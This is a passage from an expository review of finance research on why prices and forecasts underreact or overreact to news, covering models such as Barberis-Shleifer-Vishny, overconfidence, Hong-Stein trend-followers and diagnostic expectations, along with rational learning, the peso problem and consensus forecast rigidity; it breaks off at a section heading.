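Old news offers a simple test of overreaction, because prices shouldn't react to information they already reflect. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale each article about a company was by comparing its text with the previous ten articles about that company. Share prices reacted less to stale news than to fresh news, so investors partly recognised that it was old. But the return on the day of a stale story predicted a move in the opposite direction over the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively on stale news, and the reversal was larger in shares they traded heavily.

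This helps explain why inattention and salience can affect the same piece of news at different times. An investor who missed the original report will mistake a repeat for news. If others have already traded on the original, her trades push the price too far.

Old news is harder to recognise when an article combines facts from several earlier ones. *When can the market identify old news?* (Fedyk and Hodson, 2023) reports an experiment in which even finance professionals had difficulty identifying such recombined news as old. Across 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal, recombined news led to larger price moves and larger reversals than direct reprints did. The market's overall reaction to old news weakened over time, but the difference between its reactions to recombinations and reprints grew. Traders seem to have learned to ignore reprints, which are easier to recognise.

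The theory behind the experiment is that people treat reports with a common source as independent, which is called correlation neglect. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example has correctly moved from 20% to 50% after a favourable report. If she then reads an article based on the same report and counts it as new evidence, she will move to 80%, even though she has interpreted both correctly.

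Old news may also move the whole market. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, studied newspaper stories about unemployment figures that investors already had. The stories predicted the S&P 500's return the following week, and the effect reversed completely the week after that.

Some trading on old news may be a reasonable gamble. Peress and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Uncertainty about What's in the Price* that a trader often can't know whether others have already acted on her information. In their model, she judges this from recent price moves, and the dealers who quote prices allow for the chance that she is late. After a rise, purchases should therefore push the price up less than sales push it down, and Peress and Schmidt find this in the data. But if investors can predict a price reversal, the dealers have not fully allowed for late trading.

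### News that brings extreme cases to mind

News can also be vivid because of the examples it brings to mind. In *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News*, Kwon and Tang (2025) propose that investors overreact most to types of news that have occasionally had huge consequences.

Suppose that 99 product launches in 100 raise a company's value by 1%, and the other one doubles it. An average launch is then worth about 2%. If a new launch reminds investors of the famous success, and they put the chance of another at 5% instead of 1%, they will raise the share price by about 6%. If the best outcome in another category were a rise of only 3%, the same mistake would change the average from 1.02% to 1.10%, which hardly matters.

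Kwon and Tang tested this on a database of company news in 24 categories and found the differences they expected. In an earlier version, *Reactions to News and Reasoning By Exemplars* (2021), they report overreaction to leadership changes, mergers and announcements about customers, and underreaction to less extreme news such as earnings. The customer announcements they studied concern the company's own business, so this result does not contradict Cohen and Frazzini's finding that investors in a supplier were slow to notice news from its customer.

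Unlike Fedyk, Kwon and Tang do not hold the content of the news fixed. Mergers and changes of leadership are harder to value than earnings, and Ba and colleagues' experiments suggest that complexity alone can cause overreaction. Kwon and Tang's theory makes the more specific prediction that overreaction should increase with the size of a category's outliers. To separate this effect from that of complexity, researchers would need simple categories with extreme outcomes or complex categories without them.

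## Behavioural models that produce both patterns

If investors always reacted too weakly to news, share prices would show momentum but no reversals, and the opposite would be true if they simply reacted too strongly. In 1998 and 1999, three groups of economists published models that produce both patterns from a few assumptions about how investors think. A fourth model, diagnostic expectations, grew out of research on probability judgments and social stereotypes. Investors make different mistakes in each model, so the models differ in which news investors misread and for how long.

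### Seeing patterns in random earnings

Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998), in *A model of investor sentiment*, start with a company whose earnings follow a random walk. Each year they rise or fall by a fixed amount with equal probability, whatever happened before, so the best forecast of next year's earnings is this year's figure. The model's single investor, who represents the consensus, instead believes that the company is always in one of two regimes. In the mean-reverting regime, a change in earnings usually reverses the following year. In the trending regime, another change in the same direction usually follows. She thinks that switches between regimes are rare and that the mean-reverting regime is more common. After each report she uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each regime, so her only mistake is believing that the regimes exist.

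In the main example, the investor thinks that an earnings change has a one-in-three chance of being repeated in the mean-reverting regime and a three-in-four chance in the trending regime. She thinks the yearly chance of a switch is 10% from mean-reverting to trending and 30% from trending to mean-reverting. Barberis and colleagues fed 20 random earnings changes through the model. The table follows a stretch in which earnings rose five times in a row and then fell. The last column, calculated from their numbers, should always be 50%.

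| Latest earnings | Her belief that earnings are mean-reverting | Her chance of a rise next year |
|---|---|---|
| First rise | 94% | 39% |
| Second rise | 74% | 44% |
| Third rise | 56% | 48% |
| Fourth rise | 44% | 52% |
| Fifth rise | 36% | 53% |
| Fall | 74% | 56% |

After the first rise, the investor expects earnings to fall back, so she raises the share price too little. If earnings do fall, the price drops only modestly because she partly expected it, but if they rise again, she is surprised and the price jumps. A rise and a fall are equally likely, so the average return is positive, which is drift. After five rises she expects a sixth, so another rise adds little to the price, a fall lowers it sharply, and the average return is negative. One fall then restores most of her belief in mean reversion, so she expects a rebound in the last row.

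Barberis and colleagues also simulated 2,000 companies over six years. Over the next year, companies whose earnings had just risen returned 3.9 percentage points more than those whose earnings had just fallen. The gap was 1.3 points after two years of changes in the same direction, −0.7 after three and −3.1 after four. Sorting the companies by past returns gave a similar switch from momentum to reversal. The signs of these gaps matter more than their sizes, because the researchers kept earnings changes small to keep earnings from turning negative.

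Bernard and Thomas showed that real earnings aren't quite a random walk, but the model only requires investors to usually expect more reversal than occurs. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, a single earnings report has a lot of weight but little strength, and a run of good reports is the opposite.

Some evidence doesn't fit the model. When a company with several years of good earnings reports another good quarter, its shares still tend to drift upwards, although the model predicts overreaction. Barberis and colleagues suggest that investors may estimate the growth rate and the current level of earnings separately, and so be too optimistic about growth while reacting too little to the latest quarter. Shares also continue to fall after dividend cuts, which usually follow a run of bad earnings, when the model's investor should overreact to more bad news. The researchers reply that a dividend cut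 isn't part of a run of earnings figures. That is reasonable, but it gives researchers some freedom to decide afterwards which news belongs to a run.

The drift in Fink and colleagues' laboratory market is also awkward for the model, because their traders knew the exact rule that generated earnings.

### Overconfidence in private information

Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam (1998), in *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions*, distinguish between public news and what investors learn by interviewing managers, checking rumours or studying accounts. They assume that investors overestimate the accuracy of their own research but judge the reliability of public news correctly.

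Suppose an investor's research suggests that a share is worth $10 more than people thought, but the research is so noisy that a rational investor would add only $5. An overconfident investor who thinks the variance of her error is a third of its true size would add $7.50. A public report then arrives that is as reliable as her research really is. On average, it will point to a gain of $5, which a rational investor already expected. The overconfident investor still gives her research too much weight, so she lowers her estimate of the gain only to $7. The price therefore overreacts to private information and underreacts to public information, then returns to the right level as more public news arrives.

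This version produces reversals but no momentum, because the price overshoots in one jump. To produce momentum as well, Daniel and colleagues add biased self-attribution, the tendency to credit successes to skill and blame failures on bad luck. An investor who buys a share becomes more confident in her original research if good news follows, but loses little confidence if the news is bad. Public news therefore raises her confidence on average, and the price can keep moving away from the share's true value until the evidence against her view is overwhelming.

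In one simulation, the private signal is 1 when the true value is 0. The price first jumps to 0.5, the rational response to a signal of that quality. The investor then multiplies her estimate of her own precision by 1.75 each time public news confirms her view, and by 0.9 each time it does not. The average price climbs to 0.74 by the sixteenth period, then declines towards zero. The climb is the delayed overreaction that Jegadeesh and Titman considered as an explanation for momentum, though a researcher who looked only at the climb might call it underreaction.

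The model also makes the unusual prediction that an event should predict later returns only if it is related to whether the shares were mispriced. Managers, for example, tend to buy back shares when they think the market has undervalued them. Investors underreact to the announcement, so the price should continue to rise. Investors also underreact to events unrelated to mispricing, such as a regulator's decision on a drug, but the shares are as likely to have been overpriced as underpriced beforehand, so the later corrections cancel out on average. This result assumes that investors' confidence is constant. With biased self-attribution, even an unrelated event can set off drift.

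Daniel and colleagues cite a study by Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian that fits this prediction. Banks that chose to issue new shares had poor returns afterwards, but banks that issued shares to meet capital requirements did not. The comparison is good evidence that managers time their share issues, but weaker evidence for overconfidence, because managers could exploit mispricing whatever its cause.

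Evidence from Japan bears more directly on self-attribution. A review of 23 psychological studies there found essentially no tendency for people to take credit for success and excuse failure, and momentum in Japanese shares is weak. Daniel and colleagues predict that momentum will also be weak in other countries with little self-attribution bias. Japan alone provides little support for this link, because its stock market differs from others in many ways.

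### Slow news and trend-followers

Hong and Stein (1999), in *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*, focus less on individual psychology and more on how two groups of traders affect each other. "News-watchers" each know part of the news about a company and value its shares on that basis, without using the share price to work out what others know.

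Suppose some news should raise a share price by $12, but it comes in twelve parts that pass among twelve groups of news-watchers. Each group knows one part in the first month, two in the second, and so on. The price rises by $1 a month and reaches the correct level in the twelfth month. With only news-watchers in the market, prices underreact and never overshoot.

Price rises now tend to follow price rises, which attracts trend-followers. They buy after a rise and hold for a fixed time, basing each trade only on the latest price change. Those who buy soon after the news make money. But their purchases push the price up further, and later trend-followers can't tell whether a rise came from news or from earlier purchases, so some of them buy when the share is already too expensive.

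Hong and Stein calculated how the price moves when news takes a year to spread and trend-followers hold for a year. After the $12 piece of news, the price is up about $9 at six months, compared with $7 without trend-followers. The gain passes $12 in the ninth month and peaks at about $16.10 after a year, which is 34% too large. It then falls to about $10.60 in the third year before settling near $12. Trend-followers therefore shorten the underreaction but cause the overreaction.

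More sophisticated traders reduce overreaction but don't eliminate it. In another version of Hong and Stein's model, with faster news and shorter holding periods, the price overshoots by 19.7%. When traders could choose to bet against past price moves, 21% did so and the overshoot fell to 14.6%. When every trader could combine two past price changes, it fell to 12.5%. Even fully rational traders who know all the news leave some overreaction, because they won't take unlimited risk.

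Prices may respond differently to public announcements. They might rise gradually to the right level and stay there, because a trend-follower who knows the date of an announcement can buy straight afterwards and stay out later, when the price is more likely to have overshot. Hong and Stein have to add an assumption to explain why prices respond slowly to public news. They suggest that investors may all see an earnings figure but need private knowledge to work out what it means for the company's value.

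### Diagnostic expectations

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2018), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, model people who exaggerate whatever the latest news implies. For a numerical forecast, the usual form is

distorted forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast),

where θ measures the strength of the bias. If news should raise a growth forecast from 2% to 3% and θ is 0.5, the forecaster goes to 3.5%. Growth will average 3%, so her forecast is half a point too high on average. If no more news arrives, the rational forecast stays at 3%, the term in brackets becomes zero and she returns to 3%. Her first move therefore reverses without any bad news. If θ is zero, she is rational throughout.

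The model builds on Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how typical it seems. Good economic news makes a boom more likely, so a boom comes to mind more easily. To represent this, the model multiplies each outcome's correct probability by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, raised to the power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

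Suppose a lender puts the chances of a recession, an ordinary year and a boom at 25%, 50% and 25%, and good news should change them to 20%, 40% and 40%. If θ is 0.5, she changes them to 17%, 34% and 49% instead, so she overestimates the chance of a boom and underestimates the chance of a recession. Bordalo and colleagues use these two errors to explain credit cycles, in which lenders charge risky borrowers too little in good times and the cost of borrowing later jumps.

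For yes-or-no events, the bias raises the likelihood ratio to the power 1 + θ. If θ is 0.5, the forecaster who starts at 20% and receives a favourable report with a likelihood ratio of 4 treats the ratio as 8. She moves to 67% instead of 50%, then returns to 50% if she hears nothing more.

Diagnostic forecasts start from the rational forecast, so they change when the economy does. Under a simpler theory, in which people always expect recent growth to continue, they would extrapolate in the same way even after a change in policy made growth less persistent. The diagnostic model predicts that people overreact less to news about persistent series, which resembles what Afrouzi and his co-authors found in their forecasting experiment.

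Diagnostic expectations alone produce only overreaction, but a group can still underreact if its members have different information. Suppose ten forecasters each receive a different piece of news, and each piece justifies raising a forecast by 0.1 points, so all ten together justify a full point. With θ at 0.5, each forecaster overreacts to her own piece and raises her forecast by 0.15 points. The consensus therefore also rises by 0.15 points, far less than the full point justified by the group's combined information. Hong and Stein's news-watchers also know only part of the news, but they react correctly to their own part.

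The model can't explain why individuals would underreact to their own information, which Bordalo and colleagues found in forecasts of short-term interest rates. They suggest that extending the same idea might account for this.

### What each model predicts

| Explanation | Underreaction | Overreaction | Time pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined regimes in earnings | To a single earnings report or an isolated announcement | To a run of reports in the same direction | Drift after one report, reversal after several years of similar news |
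| Overconfidence | To public news | To private research, especially after public news seems to confirm it | Momentum while confidence grows, then a long reversal |
| Slow news and trend-followers | To news that spreads gradually | To price rises that earlier trend-followers caused | Momentum for about as long as trend-followers hold, then reversal |
| Diagnostic expectations | By the consensus, when information is scattered | By individuals, to the news they notice | Immediate overshoot, then reversal as the news becomes old |

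The models also need a reason why better traders don't correct these errors. Barberis and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that a bet against a mispriced share can lose money if the mispricing gets worse. A fund manager whose clients leave after losses may then have to close the bet before the price corrects. Daniel and colleagues add that overconfident investors may not go broke, because they take more risk and so can earn higher average returns.

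### Evidence that separates the models

Hong, Lim and Stein published the best-known test of slow diffusion, *Bad News Travels Slowly* (2000), after Hong and Stein had developed their model. They reasoned that news about companies that few stock analysts follow should spread more slowly. Large companies have more analysts, so they adjusted their measure of coverage for size. Among companies of similar size, momentum was stronger where coverage was low. According to Hong and Stein's account, momentum also lasted for up to about two years in those shares, compared with less than one year in shares with high coverage.

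Analyst coverage had a much larger effect among past losers than among past winners. This makes sense if companies publicise good news themselves but leave analysts to discover bad news. The difference would be harder to explain if low coverage were only a sign that investors tended to chase trends.

Hong and Stein argue that neither of the 1998 models easily predicts the coverage result. That seems right for Barberis and colleagues' model, in which everyone sees the same earnings at the same time. It is less clear for Daniel and colleagues' overconfidence model. They expected its effects to be strongest where some investors know much more than others, and companies with few analysts fit that description. These companies' shares may also be harder to trade, which would make any mispricing last longer. The test is good evidence that news spreads slowly, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence.

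Tao, Brooks and Bell (2020), in *Tomorrow's Fish and Chip Paper*, provide further support for slow diffusion. Using news about US companies from 1979 to 2016, they found that prices absorbed some articles quickly and others slowly. Fedyk's comparison of articles on the Bloomberg terminal is more direct evidence.

Another test compares price moves with and without public news. In 1998 Daniel and colleagues predicted larger long-run reversals after moves on days without public news, because private information would have caused more of those moves. Chan's 2003 comparison of moves with and without headlines fits this prediction, although sellers who need cash quickly could also explain the reversals. Hong and Stein's model allows for a similar difference, while Barberis and colleagues' model covers only public news.

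Most of the momentum profit lasted in Jegadeesh and Titman's data for 1982 to 1997, which is a problem for two of the models. In Daniel and colleagues' account of momentum, the price should have returned to its starting level or near it. In Hong and Stein's model, trend-followers should have caused some overshooting, so part of the gain would have reversed and part would have lasted.

Data on who owns shares offer another way to test these ideas. Blank, Kwon and Tang (2022) measured how readily institutional investors bought shares after good earnings announcements, and found that an investor's sensitivity to news tended to persist over time. Shares held more heavily by oversensitive investors showed less continuation and larger long-run reversals, especially after extreme price rises. This suggests that a share's owners affect whether its price underreacts or overreacts, which a model with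 one typical investor can't capture. The result supports Hong and Stein's emphasis on different kinds of trader, although their trend-followers respond to prices rather than earnings.

Overconfidence can explain heavy trading, which gives it an advantage over the other explanations. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, point out that individuals and fund managers trade heavily even when this leaves them with high risk and low returns after costs. Investors who each trust their own research too much have a reason to trade with one another. The model of Barberis and colleagues has only one investor, with nobody to trade with, so it can explain prices but not trading volume.

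### Are the models fitted to known facts?

Economists knew about momentum and long-run reversals before they built the three models of the 1990s. Eugene Fama objected in 1998 that an alternative to market efficiency must explain why investors underreact to some events and overreact to others, and must make predictions that could be tested against data and rejected. Daniel and colleagues describe a related worry, that allowing for irrationality opens "a Pandora's box of ad hoc stories". People have so many psychological biases that a researcher can probably find a combination that matches any pattern in prices.

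The objection has merit because three models with different causes all reproduce the same broad pattern, so the pattern is little evidence for any one of them. Barberis and colleagues acknowledge that psychological research doesn't show how many good earnings reports investors must see before they overreact. They chose parameter values that produce both patterns. Other values would produce only overreaction, if the investor expected too much continuation in both regimes, or only underreaction, if she expected too little in both.

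New predictions are a partial answer, and the best examples are the results on analyst coverage and days without news. But tests that use returns still face the joint-hypothesis problem, and several biases can produce similar returns. Survey forecasts let a researcher examine the alleged mistake directly and reject a theory of beliefs even if it fits share prices well.

Bordalo and colleagues use forecasts to compare diagnostic expectations with overconfidence, which implies that forecasters overreact to private information. They report that individuals also overreact to prominent public news and that the consensus sometimes overreacts too. Both findings fit diagnostic expectations better than overconfidence. Broer and Kohlhas also found that individuals overreact when forecasting growth and inflation, but they attribute this to overconfidence.

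Researchers can also estimate the strength of a bias from forecasts and use the estimate to explain other outcomes. *Real Credit Cycles*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, estimates diagnostic overreaction from US companies' forecasts and puts it into a standard business-cycle model. In the model, disappointment after excessive optimism can raise credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, by as much as they rose in 2008–09, without a large outside shock. This is stronger support than choosing θ to match credit spreads, although the result still depends on the rest of the model.

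Even with data on beliefs, researchers have some freedom in how they fit their models. In the survey work, the model explains most of the differences in how slowly consensus forecasts adjust if θ can vary between economic series, but only about half of them if θ is the same for every series. Researchers also can't test every model with surveys of earnings forecasts. Hong and Stein's trend-followers may have no opinion about earnings, so testing their role requires records of what they buy and when they sell.

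## Rational explanations: learning, regime change and rare events

Forecasters who use all their information correctly can still look biased. A researcher who studies their forecasts decades later knows how interest rates and profits turned out, and she chooses which patterns to report. Either hindsight or this selection can lead her to find overreaction or underreaction in forecasts that were rational.

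### Chance and choice of method

Fama (1998) argued in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance* that chance could explain most of the long-run patterns economists had found in share prices. Even if prices are right on average, abnormal returns will vary above and below zero by chance, so economists who look for large deviations should find overreaction about as often as underreaction. Fama thought the published findings fit this prediction. Investors seemed to overreact to the strong profits of companies that then issued shares, and to underreact to earnings reports, dividend changes, stock splits and share buybacks.

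The even split between overreaction and underreaction depends on which news one thinks investors misread. When a listed company issues more shares, its price usually falls on the announcement and keeps falling for years. Judged by the announcement, as earnings reports are, this is underreaction, but Fama counts it as overreaction to the good profits that came before. In eight of the twelve kinds of event he lists, later returns had the same sign as the return on the announcement, and in three they had the opposite sign, so by this measure underreaction is more common. Fama declined to make a formal count because some events, such as mergers, fit either label.

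He had better evidence that many of the patterns depended on how researchers measured them:

| Event | Original result | Change of method | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale of shares to the public | Investors' wealth after five years was 70% of what companies of similar size would have given them | Also match companies on book value relative to market value | Slightly over 100% |
| Later share issues | −0.42% a month | Give larger companies more weight | −0.14% a month, not significant |
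| Share buybacks | +19% over three years | Average monthly returns, adjusted for three risk factors | +0.11% a month, not significant |
| Stock splits | +7% in the following year (1975–1991) | Use an earlier period (1927–1959) | No drift |

Compounding can exaggerate a long-run effect. Suppose the shares of companies that experience some event beat similar shares by 10 percentage points in the first year, and both groups then double in value over the next four years. The gap grows to 20 percentage points, although nothing unusual happened after the first year.

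Almost every pattern shrank when researchers gave larger companies more weight. Fama suspected that models of normal returns work badly for small companies. But small companies' shares cost more to trade, so investors' mistakes about them could last longer. The change in weighting doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Fama accepted that the drift after earnings reports and momentum had survived these checks, although he considered momentum too new to be sure about. His critique therefore removes many of the examples of misreaction but leaves the two best known.

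### What happens to a pattern after publication

A pattern in stock returns that researchers found only by searching through enough data should disappear as soon as their sample ends. A reward for risk should continue after publication, while a pricing mistake should shrink as traders start to exploit it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used these differences to study 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

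In the original samples, the average return was 0.58% a month. It was 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Data mining can explain at most the 26% decline, because some traders probably read drafts of the studies and began trading on them before publication. The other 32 percentage points are a minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened all the patterns. But when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, they found that returns still fell by 53% after publication. Returns also stayed higher for predictors that relied on small, illiquid or volatile shares, where betting against a mispricing costs more. Compensation for risk doesn't easily explain either result.

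This is strong evidence against the view that published anomalies are mostly flukes, but it is less informative about misreaction in particular. The 97 predictors include many that have nothing to do with news, such as company size. Most of the portfolios also weighted small and large companies equally, the practice that worried Fama. The figure of a quarter is an average, so some individual patterns may be entirely due to chance.

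### Learning an unknown average

Rational investors can also produce a real pattern in returns that they could not have exploited. Suppose a company's dividends vary around an average of $5 a year, which never changes. Investors require a 5% return, so the share would be worth $100 if they knew the average. They don't, so they estimate it as the average of the dividends they have seen. After four good years with an average of $6, they price the share at $120. The fifth dividend is $5, which lowers their estimate to $5.80 and the price to $116. Over that year they receive a $5 dividend and lose $4 on the price, a return of 0.8% instead of the 5% they expected.

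A century of data may show that high prices came before low returns, but this doesn't prove that investors overreacted to good dividends, because they didn't know the true average dividend. When the price was $120, that average could just as well have been $7, which would have made the price too low. *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* (Lewellen and Shanken, 2002) shows that investors may even know that returns tend to reverse and still be unable to profit, because they can't tell whether today's price is too high or too low. Earlier, *How Learning in Financial Markets Generates Excess Volatility and Predictability* (Timmermann, 1993) reported simulations in which learning about the growth rate of dividends can help explain both predictable returns and excessive volatility.

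Learning can produce apparent underreaction too. Suppose investors start out believing that the average dividend is $4, as firmly as if they had seen ten years of such dividends. The price starts at $80. If every dividend is then $5, the price rises to about $82 after one year and only to $90 after ten. Lewellen and Shanken conclude that learning can lead to reversals, continued moves or neither, depending on what investors believed at first and how dividends behave. They argue that many tests of market efficiency can't distinguish rational learning from irrationality, but they don't claim that learning explains any particular anomaly.

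Because this theory allows every pattern, it needs other constraints, and it has two. The first is the number of companies. A rational forecaster's errors average zero across all the situations she considered possible. The history of one national stock market is only one such situation, but thousands of companies provide many. If investors' starting beliefs roughly match the range of companies that exist, investors will be too hopeful about some companies and too gloomy about others, and the errors will cancel out. A pattern that recurs across thousands of companies for decades therefore requires starting beliefs that were wrong in the same way about most of them.

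Explanations based on learning also require that investors could not have exploited the pattern at the time. Jegadeesh and Titman's momentum strategy used only past returns, and it remained profitable before trading costs in later data. Learning about dividends does not explain why those profits were available.

Investors may instead form beliefs about future prices by learning from past ones. In *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (Adam, Marcet and Nicolini, 2016), this learning produces both momentum and later reversals. The model departs slightly from fully rational expectations, so it lies between the rational and behavioural explanations.

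### Slow learning about interest rates

Learning can explain errors that last for decades only if it is very slow. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) show in *Learning about the Long Run* that learning can be this slow. In their model, a short-term interest rate has a permanent part, whose changes last, and a temporary part, whose changes fade. Forecasters see only the total. When the rate rises from 4% to 5%, they have to judge how much of the rise will last. If they expect most of it to fade and it doesn't, they will have revised their forecasts too little. They learn only a little from the error, because a temporary change that fades slowly looks almost the same as a permanent one.

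The model's forecasters start in 1951, with a central estimate that permanent changes account for only about 9% of the variance of new shocks. That estimate was reasonable at the time because the yield on British government bonds with no maturity date had not risen above 6% since 1727. US interest rates then rose until the early 1980s and fell for most of the next four decades, so forecasters who kept expecting a return to normal were wrong in the same direction for years.

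Farmer and colleagues gave the forecasters in their model the actual interest rates, had them update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and compared their errors with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll. Between 1981 and 2019, the survey's forecasts of the Treasury bill rate a year ahead were too high by 0.70 percentage points on average, and the model's by 0.51. For forecasts three quarters ahead, the error-on-revision coefficient was 0.62 in the survey and 0.89 in the model. Both coefficients are positive, which indicates underreaction.

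A similar model of economic growth produced overreaction. The coefficient was −1.46 for the Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts five years ahead and −1.22 in the model. The model fits growth less well in other respects. Its forecasts two years ahead were 1.65 points too high on average, compared with 0.27 for the Budget Office's.

To find out what determines the sign, the researchers simulated interest rates with known properties and varied the forecasters' starting beliefs. The table gives the average error-on-revision coefficient over 500 simulations.

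| Starting beliefs about how long changes in rates last | One quarter ahead | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too short | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Too long | −0.52 | −0.53 |

In all three cases, the forecasters processed every figure correctly. Those whose initial estimates were too low were still well below the true value after almost 70 years. The sign of the coefficient in a survey may therefore reflect what forecasters believed before the sample began, and it may differ between periods.

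The close fit to the survey is less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors. Their best defence is that forecasters who were less certain at the start about how long changes last would have made errors of about the same size overall.

The theory also has limits. Learning is fast when changes fade quickly or when a pattern repeats regularly, as the seasons do, so errors in forecasts of such series should not last. But in the forecasting experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, people overreacted most to the series whose changes faded fastest. Farmer and colleagues set out to explain the consensus forecast, and they suggest adding diagnostic expectations to their model to account for overreaction by individuals.

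### The peso problem

Mexico fixed the peso's exchange rate against the dollar from 1954 to 1976. For years, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, as if investors expected a devaluation. None came until August 1976, when the government let the peso float and it soon lost more than a third of its value. Economists now use "peso problem" for forecasts that look biased because forecasters rightly allowed for a rare event that did not occur in the sample.

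Suppose a currency has a 5% chance each year of losing 40% of its value, and otherwise stays the same. The correct forecast is an average loss of 2% a year. The chance of 20 years without a devaluation is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. If that happens, every forecast would be two percentage points too pessimistic. A standard statistical test would reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational with great confidence, because her error was the same every year. The chance of exactly one devaluation is 38%, which would make her forecasts look right on average, and the chance of two or more is 26%, which would make her look too optimistic.

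Rational forecasts can also look like overreaction when a rare event doesn't occur in the sample. Suppose a devaluation would cause a 40% loss, and news during each year moves its probability from 5% to either 8% or 2%. The forecaster correctly changes her expected loss from 2% to either 3.2% or 0.8%. If no devaluation occurs in the sample, her error is larger when she raised her estimate than when she lowered it. The error-on-revision coefficient is then exactly −1, as it would be if the news had been worthless.

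The explanation becomes less plausible as years pass without the event. With a 5% yearly chance, 60 years without a devaluation would happen less than 5% of the time. Researchers can also pool many countries, or look at a sample in which the event did occur. Momentum passes that last check fairly well. A sample without a crash would exaggerate its profits, but the strategy was profitable on average between 1990 and 2009, even with its 2009 crash. Without such checks, researchers could attribute any one-sided error to a disaster that forecasters feared but that never happened.

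### Structural uncertainty or bias?

The rational explanations assume that investors process news well but don't know how the economy works, whereas behavioural economists usually assume the reverse. Brav and Heaton (2002), in *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies*, compared the two and found that their mathematics and predictions are so similar that they are hard to tell apart.

Suppose a company earned $1 a share in each of seven years and then $2 in each of the next three. An investor who forecasts $2 may have good reason to think the business changed three years ago, or she may be giving too much weight to recent results because they come to mind easily. If the business did not change, she has overreacted by the same amount in either case. An investor who forecasts the ten-year average of $1.30 has underreacted if the business did change, whether out of conservatism or because she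 reasonably doubted the change.

Barberis and colleagues' model of investor sentiment is close to a model of rational learning. Its investor believes that earnings switch between two regimes, and if past data had given her good reason to believe this, the same calculations would describe a rational investor with an incorrect theory. But a rational investor would gradually abandon the theory over years of contrary evidence, while the investor in the model never does.

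Brav and Heaton add that even if investors' mistakes cause an anomaly, its disappearance may depend on rational learning. Traders who could correct the price, and the clients whose money they manage, first have to convince themselves that the pattern is neither a reward for risk nor a fluke. This may be why McLean and Pontiff found little further decline in anomaly returns in the first two years after publication and more from the third year on, although their yearly estimates are imprecise.

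### Evidence that learning and rare events can't explain

Laboratory experiments remove most of the uncertainty that the rational explanations rely on. Massey and Wu's subjects knew how the urns worked, so they didn't have to learn the structure. The researchers compared each answer with the correct probability rather than with what happened next, so the absence of a rare event couldn't distort the results. Subjects still misreacted, and prices drifted in Fink and colleagues' laboratory market even though traders knew the exact rule for earnings. These experiments can't show how large such mistakes are among professionals, but they show that people can misreact even when they know how the news is generated.

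Betting markets are less controlled, since nobody gives bettors the true odds. But one missing event can't bias a sample as large as Augenblick and colleagues' much, and bettors have had thousands of similar games to learn from. Prices still moved too much early in games and too little near the end.

The drift after earnings reports is also hard to explain by slow learning. The link between one quarter's earnings and the next, which Bernard and Thomas thought investors had missed, recurs at thousands of companies every year, so by Farmer and colleagues' reasoning investors should have learned it quickly. Learning explains even less of Fedyk's result on the Bloomberg terminal. Traders had the same past data and faced the same rare risks whichever article they read, yet prices took longer to adjust to news that Bloomberg had placed less prominently.

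## Surveys of professional forecasters

Unlike share prices, surveys of economists record each person's forecast as well as the average. The average forecast usually responds too little to news, while individual forecasts often respond too much.

### Consensus forecasts move too little

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed the errors of consensus forecasts on their latest revisions. Their main data came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts from about 40 economists each quarter. In the 2010 working-paper version, they estimated a coefficient of 1.23 for US inflation between 1969 and 2010, with a standard error of 0.50. When the consensus rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to be 1.23 points above the new forecast.

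They interpret this as information rigidity, meaning that news reaches forecasters slowly or imperfectly. Two models lead to the same equation. In the sticky-information model, forecasters update only occasionally, but do so perfectly. If a share λ of them don't update in a given quarter, the consensus moves only 1 − λ of the way to the right forecast. The coefficient is the ratio of the distance left to the distance moved, λ/(1 − λ), so a value of 1.23 implies that λ is 0.55 and that forecasters update every six to seven months on average. In the noisy-information model, each forecaster updates every quarter, but from an unreliable signal that she rightly discounts. If she gives new information a weight of G, the coefficient is (1 − G)/G, and 1.23 implies a weight of 0.45.

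The sticky-information model is implausible if taken literally. If more than half of forecasters ignored the news each quarter, about half of individual forecasts would stay the same. But Bordalo and colleagues found that only about 5% of forecasters leave their inflation forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next, and 2% their forecast of real economic growth. The noisy-information model fits these figures better.

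Both models also imply that once the regression includes the revision, nothing else that forecasters knew should help to predict their error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that past inflation, interest rates and oil prices each predicted errors on their own, but not once the revision was included. Unemployment still helped to predict errors with the revision included. They also found a similar coefficient on the revision when they pooled forecasts of several variables from 12 industrial countries.

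Rigidity fell after a few quarters of recession, and forecasts made shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001 showed little of it. Forecasters seem to update their forecasts faster after large, obvious shocks than after ordinary news, as one would expect if inattention causes part of the delay.

A positive consensus coefficient shows that forecasters don't all have full information, but it doesn't show that any of them is irrational. To test for irrationality, researchers have to compare each forecaster's errors with her own revisions.

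### Individual forecasts often move too much

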